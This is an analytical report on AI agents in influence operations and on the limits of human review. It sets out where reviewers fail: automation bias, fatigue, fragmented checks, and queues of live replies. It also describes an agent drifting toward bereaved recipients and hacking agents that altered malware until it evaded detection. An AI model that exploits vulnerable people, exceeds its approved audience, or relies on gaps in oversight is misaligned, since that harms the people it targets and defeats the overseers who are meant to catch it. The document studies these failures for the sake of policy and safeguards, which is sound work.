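Machines wrote the messages in all four operations. There is less evidence about how individuals were selected than about the other decisions, partly because selection leaves few traces. A platform sees who received a message and an AI company may see a profile, but neither would see the choice if operators made it in a meeting, in a spreadsheet or in their heads.

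None of the four shows a machine revising a campaign by itself. In other operations where there is evidence of revision, the feedback came from people or ordinary opinion polls. Meta describes a Russian campaign that promoted the presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans and ran surveys to measure whether they viewed him positively. Surveys are slower than counting replies, but they come closer to measuring what the sponsor wanted to know.

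### Whether the evidence from hacking carries over

Anthropic found that in hacking operations, people kept control of selecting targets and reviewing results. It made no such general finding about influence operations.

Even within one hacking operation, the amount of delegation varied from one decision to the next. In GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, Claude ran commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. The same group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involvement.

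A human decision about one target can also bring many others into an operation. In one of the criminal cases, hackers broke into a software supplier and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If a person had picked the supplier, that would count as human target selection, even if no one had considered the 200 customers individually. Similarly, the operators who cloned the activist's account picked one man and gained access to all his contacts.

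Hackers have reasons to keep choosing targets themselves, and propagandists may not share those reasons. An intrusion can expose valuable tools or provoke a government, and criminals want to know whether a victim can pay. Hackers also review what they steal in order to turn it into money or intelligence. Propagandists lose little by messaging the wrong person. Based on potential losses alone, they should be more willing than hackers to let a machine select individuals.

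Operators may keep the review of results for themselves, rather than leave it to machines, because they have to show somebody that the campaign is working. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations that used invented journalists and a think tank. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", had a supposed research platform, and the Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", planted articles and posted comments in bulk. OpenAI describes internal reporting in both, which suggests that people in each organisation were still following the work. Staff who write such reports have an interest in making the results look good, so a sponsor may not learn much from this kind of review.

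The clearest example of a machine revising its own work also comes from hacking. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, when one had, changed the software until it was no longer detected. They could do this unsupervised because detection was an easy test of success. An influence campaign has no such test for whether someone has changed their mind. That may hold back the automation of the seventh decision more than any wish to keep people in charge, though not for operators who are content to maximise replies or views, which they can count.

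### How little response most campaigns got

Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The company rated eight operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The Kenyan operation was in Category One, three were in Category Two and three in Category Three. Only the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which had an FM radio station, reached Category Four. The widest genuine reach came from established state media, which had audiences before anyone involved used AI.

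One Telegram post that Claude had written for the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova got only about 2,000 views. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh was in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them.

Meta's cases are more mixed. A Russian network built a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with AI-generated analysts who appeared in videos. The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, or about $16 a follower if no one followed both accounts. The Israeli network spent $100 on advertisements and had about 248,000 Instagram followers. Meta does not say how many of them were real people, and a network that posts fake comments might also acquire fake followers.

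The Iranian network had 79,400 followers, a lot for a state-backed campaign. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that its reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The network mainly produced memes about American politics, which people may follow and share because they already agree with them.

Low engagement in these cases is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still being built, and in several cases it banned the operators before they could gather an audience. The companies can also report only the operations they find, and a campaign that blends in well might attract more people and be less likely to be found.

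Public engagement is also a poor measure of private persuasion. If the false activist talked one contact into passing on information or joining a protest, the conversation might leave no public trace. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, so it would not capture that result. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two based on its public distribution, and could not confirm how much genuine engagement its amplifying accounts attracted. The rating therefore does not show whether the private conversations worked, although they are the part of the operation most relevant to the selection of individuals.

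The evidence fits DiResta's October 2026 view that the effect of these campaigns on public opinion is still an open question. Her opening examples are an Iranian propaganda institution that used Claude to draft its doctrine and a former Sputnik Moldova editor who used it to write articles. Both were already established in this kind of work and used AI to do it faster. In several of its cases, Anthropic similarly describes Claude as taking the place of a sub-editor in a newsroom that people already ran.

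The Iranian institutions also used Claude to draft invented identities, databases of targets and schedules for spreading posts. A model that drafts a schedule influences when posts go out. If staff adopt the draft unchanged, Claude may effectively have made the decision, and the table's division between people and machines would understate the machine's part.

### What military planners and think tanks have proposed

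Some proposals would give machines a larger part in the decisions for which there is the least field evidence. In a document reported by The Intercept, Special Operations Command sought software for selecting individuals, writing messages to them and replying to them live.

The document also implies that people would be selected because they had disputed the command's messages. An officer who approved such a rule in advance could not know the recipients' names. Some recipients would be hostile propagandists, but others might be journalists or ordinary people who had noticed that a message was false. An officer who saw the names could tell these groups apart in at least some cases, whereas software that responds to any disagreement would treat them alike.

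The command's spokesman cited human oversight, which could mean that an officer sees a profile and a draft and decides whether to send anything. It could also mean only that an officer approves the topic and the software answers whoever disagrees. The document is a request for technology, so it is evidence that the command wanted these systems but not that it has either one.

Yayboke's proposal, in which agents suggest times and places to commanders, is closer to the first of these. A commander would still decide the timing, but the agent would choose which options the commander sees. A commander offered three times for sending a message to harbour workers might never ask why the message is aimed at them.

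The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has proposed a "Digital Case Officer", named after the intelligence officers who recruit and handle informants. Recruitment depends much more on the individual than a political campaign does. A case officer must pick one person, gain their trust and answer them over weeks or months, and a mistake can put that person in prison or worse.

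The closest real example is the operation that sought informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, and Claude translated the candidates' answers as they arrived. The operator stayed in the conversations throughout, and Anthropic suspects the results were meant for a human case officer. But an operator who can't read the language has to rely on the model's translation to know what either side has said.

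## What a human reviewer can catch

Even a reviewer who understands every word of a conversation needs time to read it. Suppose the harbour campaign grows to 1,000 accounts that each send 20 messages a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each message can read 960 in an eight-hour day, so the campaign needs 21 full-time reviewers to read all 20,000. In 30 seconds, a reviewer can notice an insult or an obvious falsehood, but doesn't have time to open the recipient's profile and check whether its posts come from the right person and support the system's guesses. If that check takes ten minutes per message, the campaign needs about 417 reviewers.

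To check every message thoroughly, a sponsor would need a staff about as large as the Internet Research Agency's, and would lose much of the saving that made agents attractive. Most sponsors who review every message will probably give each one only a quick look.

### Errors that get past a reviewer

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. The hit rate is the share of unacceptable messages that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable messages that the reviewer stops. The sponsor's rules determine which messages are unacceptable. Suppose that the harbour campaign's rules forbid invented accusations of crime and any approach to children or the recently bereaved, and that 1% of its messages, or 200 a day, break these rules.

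If 200 of 20,000 messages break a rule, reviewers who catch 70% of violations and wrongly stop 5% of acceptable messages will stop 140 of the 200 and miss 60. They will also stop 990 of the 19,800 acceptable messages. Only 140 of the 1,130 messages they stop will have broken a rule, because acceptable messages greatly outnumber violations. Searches for people with a rare trait return mostly wrong names for the same reason.

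The reviewers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they stop a message, but they will then miss more bad messages. The last column of the table shows the result if they cut false alarms to 1% while their ability to tell good messages from bad stays the same. This column uses the standard equal-variance model from signal detection theory, the statistical study of such judgements.

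| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 44% |
| Unacceptable messages stopped | 140 | 88 |
| Unacceptable messages missed | 60 | 112 |
| Acceptable messages stopped | 990 | 198 |
| Share of stopped messages that broke a rule | 12% | 31% |

A manager who learns that seven out of eight stopped messages were harmless will probably push for fewer false alarms. Reducing them speeds up deliveries but also nearly doubles the number of forbidden messages sent each day.

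### How attention wears down

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each message sees an unacceptable one about every 50 minutes. After an hour of harmless drafts, the reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. Most of the messages a reviewer stops also turn out to be acceptable, which discourages the reviewer from stopping more.

An experiment with a coding agent shows how quickly this can happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. A reviewer in the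 harbour campaign would get through 50 messages in 25 minutes. If reviewers caught 5% of the day's 200 unacceptable messages, the whole team would stop 10.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But software can recognise a destructive command much more easily than judge whether a particular person should receive a message.

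Reviewers often don't know when their attention has lapsed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote short Python programs. Some programs contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor who asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about what they have missed.

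A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a program that had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had handled one correct program in between. These numbers are small. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

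### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in a national security setting with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People changed their answer 23% of the time.

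Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often they were wrong.

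Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the errors by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The analysis covered easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

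Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against the other group's 52%, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the original difference. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates the groups' distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

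Message reviewers may be more prone to automation bias than these participants, who had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Reviewers see the machine's choice first. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers in the harbour campaign would face this higher risk if 99% of its messages were acceptable.

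Professional experience does not reliably stop people from following biased AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. According to a European Commission summary, human oversight did not prevent discrimination when the AI discriminated. Decisions made with a fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still influenced them. Similarly, in a University of Washington study described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people screening job applicants reproduced the racial preferences of simulated AI recommendations.

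This kind of bias is hard to catch by reviewing one case at a time, because each recommendation may look reasonable. A reviewer who checked the harbour campaign's messages one by one would also find it hard to notice if the software sent its most aggressive messages mainly to one ethnic group.

### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer was known.

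By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people engage more with a plan than with the steps that carry it out.

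Other research on agents supports fatigue as an explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request gave too little information about what would happen to their files. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes one.

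Approving fewer steps can be a sensible use of attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approval but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. In the terms used for the seven decisions, they move from in the loop to on the loop. This works best when mistakes are visible. A programmer may see that a program has crashed, but most people ignore both good and bad messages in a messaging campaign, so the operator can't tell from silence that a message went to the wrong person.

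### When review helps

Reviewers do better when they can see what an action would lead to. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on whether to approve an agent's requests. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the requests, while keeping the choice between approving and denying the same.

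| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

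Most of the improvement coincided with giving reviewers more information. The difference between the log and the version organised by consequence could be due to chance. The groups that caught more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. If the harbour campaign's reviewers performed as well as the last group, they would stop about 152 of the 200 unacceptable messages, along with about 2,800 acceptable ones. This estimate may be optimistic, because people have more reason to stay alert when half the requests they see are harmful than when only one in a hundred is.

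Time and skill help too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose hidden defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The extra time may have helped them catch the defects, but part of it was spent finding and fixing them. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For a reviewer of political messages, knowing the town and its people presumably matters more than knowing the software.

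Feedback may also help. Participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier programs had performed, though practice could explain some of the improvement. A reviewer in an influence campaign may never get comparable feedback, because nobody tells the sponsor that the ferry worker's profile was wrong.

A reviewer can also improve on a machine's recommendation by using information the machine lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making better use of additional information. But a reviewer who overrules a machine can introduce prejudice. The review reports that judges' departures from sentencing advice were associated with race, and with longer sentences for Black defendants.

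### The reviewed comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, in an experiment that became public in 2025. In a description of the experiment that the forum's moderators published, the researchers said they had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful" (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

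The review did not prevent an outcry. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (The Express Tribune, *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers replied that the project had ethics approval and that its benefits outweighed its risks. But they decided not to publish the results (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

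The main objections were that forum members had not agreed to take part and did not know that an AI was writing to them. These objections applied equally to every comment, and the researchers had settled both matters before there were any comments to review. They believed that disclosure would make the study unfeasible, so a reviewer working within their plan could not have fixed the problem by editing a comment.

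The Decoder reported that the comments also included invented identities and experiences. A reviewer looking for insults or dangerous advice could approve a false life story because it was polite. The same reviewer could have stopped it if instructed to reject invented experiences.

The Decoder also reports that, according to the study documents, personalised comments had a success rate of 18%, generic ones 17% and ordinary users about 3%. Personalisation apparently added so little that a check on the use of personal data would have left almost all of the persuasive effect intact.

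### What is known about review in the Lavender system

Lavender is an Israeli military system that selects people for attack. It is relevant here because the dispute over it concerns how much a person checks before approving a machine's choice of individual. A mistake can kill the person selected and anyone nearby, so the case can't be used to estimate how much harm a messaging campaign does.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reported that the AI system of the same name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. It alleged that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had selected someone, or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.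 The Washington Times (2024) notes that the reporting relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The army disputed the account. It said the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

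The public evidence doesn't establish how long officers typically spent on each person. One source gave the 20-second figure when describing their own practice, and the army's statement describes what analysts are required to do, which may differ from what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if reviews were as hurried as alleged, the likely causes were automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets.

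One officer would need 206 hours, or about five weeks of work, to do 37,000 reviews at 20 seconds each, and about three years at ten minutes each. But more time would not have helped if officers had checked only whether the target was male. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover gives the system's reported error rate as 10%. If that means one in ten of the people marked was not a militant, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, and even a careful check of sex would have missed every man among them.

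If Kahn and colleagues are right, the confidence level that commanders chose affected who was on the list more than any officer's review of a name did. The confidence level has the same role in a messaging system.

### What a single message does not show

Suppose a reviewer reads a draft in which a supposed neighbour tells the ferry worker that a larger harbour would mean more noise at night. The message is polite and plausible, and nothing in it shows that the noise complaints in the worker's profile came from a stranger's forum account. Reviewers in Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment could correct such errors because they saw the profile. But seeing the profile helps only if the reviewer also has time to check its sources, because a summary of the wrong person's posts looks much like a summary of the right person's.

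Reviewers also have difficulty seeing the combined effect of many messages when they read only one. When the harbour agent sends 93% of its messages to bereaved people, each draft may only ask how the recipient is doing. Splitting the work among reviewers makes the pattern harder to notice. If five personas each write once to the ferry worker and the system assigns the drafts at random among 21 reviewers, there is about a 60% chance that five different people will read them. Each would approve a single friendly message without knowing that the ferry worker would get the same argument from five apparent strangers.

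Hossain and colleagues give a comparable example from office work. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer connects it with the earlier copying. Even when the history was organised by consequence, participants approved 22 of 80 harmful requests that they could recognise only by connecting them with earlier steps.

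Review also delays replies in live conversations. The campaign's 21 reviewers can read a total of 2,520 messages an hour. If half of the day's 20,000 messages are replies that need approval during two hours in the evening, the reviewers will get through 5,040 of them and leave 4,960 waiting. Someone at the back of the queue will wait about two more hours. By then the ferry worker may have changed the subject, asked whether the neighbour is real, or mentioned a death in the family, and a reply that a reviewer approved for the earlier conversation may no longer be suitable. If the system rewrites the reply, the new draft also needs approval and has to go back into the queue.

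## Which rules require a person to decide

Sponsors can choose how much human review a campaign gets, unless a rule sets a minimum. The main American military and European rules sometimes require human approval or oversight, but usually of a plan, a set of messages or the design of a system. None clearly requires a person to approve each individual an influence campaign contacts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, comes closest, but it applies only if the decision to send a message significantly affects the recipient.

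| Rule | Does it cover influence on individuals? | What must a person decide? | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctrine on psychological operations | Yes, if they are foreign | The programme, with its possible audiences, and each series of messages | Everyone outside the US military |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | No, in its January 2023 text | The use of force, with "appropriate levels" of judgment | Cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, anything that is not a weapon system |
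| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the effect on the person is significant | The decision about that person | National security; decisions that rest on consent, a contract or a specific law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, for systems meant to influence votes, from December 2027 | No particular decision, but a person must be able to oversee and stop the system | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
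| EU regulation on political advertising | Yes, for online political advertising | Nothing; it restricts the data that advertisers can use | Personal opinions; party messages to members |

### How American commanders approve psychological operations

The US military's own instruction on psychological operations is not public. The web page for the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016) gives little more than a title, a date and a notice that the document is controlled. MISO was the military's name for psychological operations from 2010 to December 2025. A doctrine manual from 2014, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations*, describes the approval chain in public, though newer doctrine may differ in detail. It divides the work into three levels:

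- A programme is the basic plan. It lists the objectives, the possible audiences, the themes to stress or avoid, the permitted media and whether the United States will admit to being the source. The Secretary of Defense normally approves it.
- A series is a set of messages and actions that serve one objective with one audience. The commander of the unit that produced the series approves it first, and it then goes through the staff of higher commands for final approval.
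- A product is a single item, such as a leaflet, a broadcast or a video.

Starting an approved programme requires a separate order, which also sets who may approve series. The regional commander then delegates this approval authority "to the lowest practical level", which can mean the commander of a unit in the field. The manual says a quick, uncomplicated process is crucial and warns commanders against adding staff checks that cause delay. But someone must still approve a series before its production begins.

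For the harbour campaign, this chain would put people in charge of the goal, the population and the wording of prepared messages. It would cover the selection of individuals only in some cases. The manual allows an audience of one person, so a programme could name the ferry worker. If it lists "harbour workers" instead, the approval covers a group, and the chain would allow software to decide which worker gets which message and when.

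The approval chain is poorly suited to live replies, because nobody can approve a text before production when its content depends on what the recipient has just written. The manual gives an example from Afghanistan, where insurgents tried to talk back to American messages on their own radio networks. Soldiers could broadcast without answering, but an agent would answer. The manual does allow face-to-face conversations, which soldiers presumably hold without clearing each sentence, and it requires all messages to stay within the programme's limits. A commander could argue that an agent's replies deserve the same freedom. The controlled instruction may cover this, but outsiders can't check.

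The approval chain also depends on approvers who are trained in psychological operations. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) found that 10 of 32 manned psychological operations detachments in the Army Reserve had no qualified commander, partly because full training can take years. The active-duty groups were well below their authorised strength and deployed more often than the Army's standard allows. These shortages weaken the first approval in the chain and give commanders a reason to want software that does more of the work.

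The Department of War's December 2025 memo restoring the old name also ordered a revision of the controlled instruction. The whole change must be complete by the end of September 2026. The memo does not mention AI.

American rules for openly attributed communication are more explicit. Under a Pentagon instruction on AI in public affairs, each part of the department must plan for staff to oversee and approve generative AI output before using it in public material, according to ExecutiveGov. Public affairs images made with AI should disclose that AI was used. The 2014 manual treats public affairs and psychological operations as separate activities, so the instruction probably doesn't cover messages sent under a false name, whose recipients are less able to judge the source.

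### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

Human approval at each stage does not prevent a harmful campaign if the people approving it support its aims. The Reuters investigation *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (Bing and Schectman, 2024) described how the US military used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, when Filipinos had little access to any other vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign began in spring 2020 and later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where the military used it to tell Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatine and so break religious law.

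People made the decisions that Reuters traced. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed an order that let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against China and Russia. The general in charge of special operations in the Pacific pressed for the campaign, and soldiers and contractors in Florida carried it out. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the campaign, which they could have blocked under the earlier arrangement.

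An officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." A reviewer who checked the posts against the operation's aim would have approved them, just as the reviewers in the Zurich experiment on Reddit approved theirs. Resistance came from outside the military chain of command. Facebook complained to the Pentagon about the accounts, and in spring 2021 the Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages. The State Department's loss of its veto probably mattered more than any number of extra reviewers inside the military would have.

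### Directive 3000.09 and military AI

The Department of Defense's best-known rule on human control of machines, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An influence agent that picks recipients and writes to them works similarly. But the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". It covers "non-kinetic" force, which might be read to include messages, but only when a weapon system applies that force. For the directive to apply, someone would first have to classify the messaging software as a weapon.

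The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Its stricter requirements apply to the system as a whole. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs a new review if it has substantially different algorithms or intended targets.

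That last requirement would be useful in an influence campaign. When the harbour agent drifted towards bereaved people, it had in effect acquired a new set of targets. A rule that stopped the campaign when its recipients no longer matched the approved audience would have returned the decision to a person, provided that someone had described the audience precisely enough for software to detect the change.

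The directive binds only the Pentagon. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The directive may already be out of date. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as its latest revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and ordered annual reviews after that. A July analysis on the law site Just Security urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The memorandum does not call for the directive to cover influence operations.

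The memorandum's general requirements cover influence software, since they apply to all AI that national security agencies adopt. One requirement is controllability, which the memorandum defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes" of a system and correct it when necessary. That amounts to having a person on the loop. An officer who watches reply rates and can halt the campaign would arguably meet the definition without reviewing any individual recipient. The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that this places responsibility within the chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum's civil liberties guarantees mostly concern American citizens, while psychological operations are by definition aimed at foreigners. Some of the details will remain in a classified annex.

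NATO and British policies are similarly broad. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use apply to all AI and call for "clear human responsibility". The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, also covers more than weapons. Both would apply to a British or allied influence agent, but neither lists which choices about a recipient a person has to make.

Recent American proposals concentrate on lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system. That would bring more target-selection software under the rules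 for weapons, but not software that selects people for persuasion. For influence operations, Yayboke would forbid domestic use of these agents and any content that encourages harm to civilians, but his "multiple points of control" do not include a list of decisions that must stay with a person.

*The Digital Case Officer*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's proposal for using AI in espionage, would reserve three things for an accountable human: the final decision to recruit someone, the tasks given to that person, and actions that carry significant risk. In its fictional example, an officer authorises contact with one foreign researcher, but the software writes the messages. It chats with the researcher for about a week behind an anonymous persona, and the officer takes over once the researcher offers a secure way to talk. The document also warns that an AI might exploit a personal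 tragedy in a way that a human officer would refuse to. In the example, this could happen during the week when the software is chatting alone, and the officer might find out only from the log.

### Whether a tailored message counts as a significant decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal effects or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

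In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, companies could have avoided the law by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

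Suppose a data company scores the residents of the port town, and the sponsor writes to everyone who scores above 60%. By the court's reasoning, the company has made the decision about the ferry worker, even though the sponsor sends the message. Adding a nominal reviewer would not make the decision a human one, because guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who spends 30 seconds on a draft and never opens the profile would probably not qualify.

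It is harder to tell whether the message significantly affects the ferry worker, and the SCHUFA case is little help because a refused loan obviously matters. The 2018 guidelines state that most targeted advertising is unlikely to have a significant effect, but that some can, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the advertisement reaches them and whether it exploits a known weakness. Their example is a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

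By these tests, one polite message about harbour noise would probably not count. The ferry worker can ignore it, and the experiments on tailoring suggest that using the worker's profile adds very little to its effect. A long conversation with a grieving person is more likely to count if software chose that person as likely to answer, because it exploits a weakness and the person doesn't expect a machine. An offer to become an informant is the strongest case, because merely receiving it can put someone in danger.

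Article 22 of the GDPR measures the effect on one person at a time, so a campaign that shifts 5,000 people slightly could decide a local referendum without significantly affecting any of them. The opposing argument is that voting is a fundamental right, so any covert attempt to change a person's vote is significant.

Other parts of the GDPR are a more obvious obstacle to covert campaigns. An organisation that obtains someone's data from elsewhere must tell that person who it is and where the data came from by the time it first contacts them. It also needs a special justification to process data that reveal political opinions. An organisation that secretly profiles someone and then messages them while posing as a neighbour breaks the disclosure rule, even if people approved the message. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour inside it, although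 a foreign government is unlikely to pay a fine. It does not cover member states' own national security work.

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general restriction on significant automated decisions and allows them, subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which include political opinions. The act treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result.

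### The EU's AI Act and political advertising rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has since February 2025 banned the use of AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans the use of systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and both bans apply even if a person approves the use.

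Both bans apply to a system with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, so the sponsor of the harbour campaign couldn't escape them by arguing that nobody had chosen to target the bereaved. But a regulator would still have to decide whether grief counts as a social situation, and whether being talked into voting against a harbour is a significant harm. Significant harm would be much easier to prove if the system had defrauded someone or driven them to self-harm.
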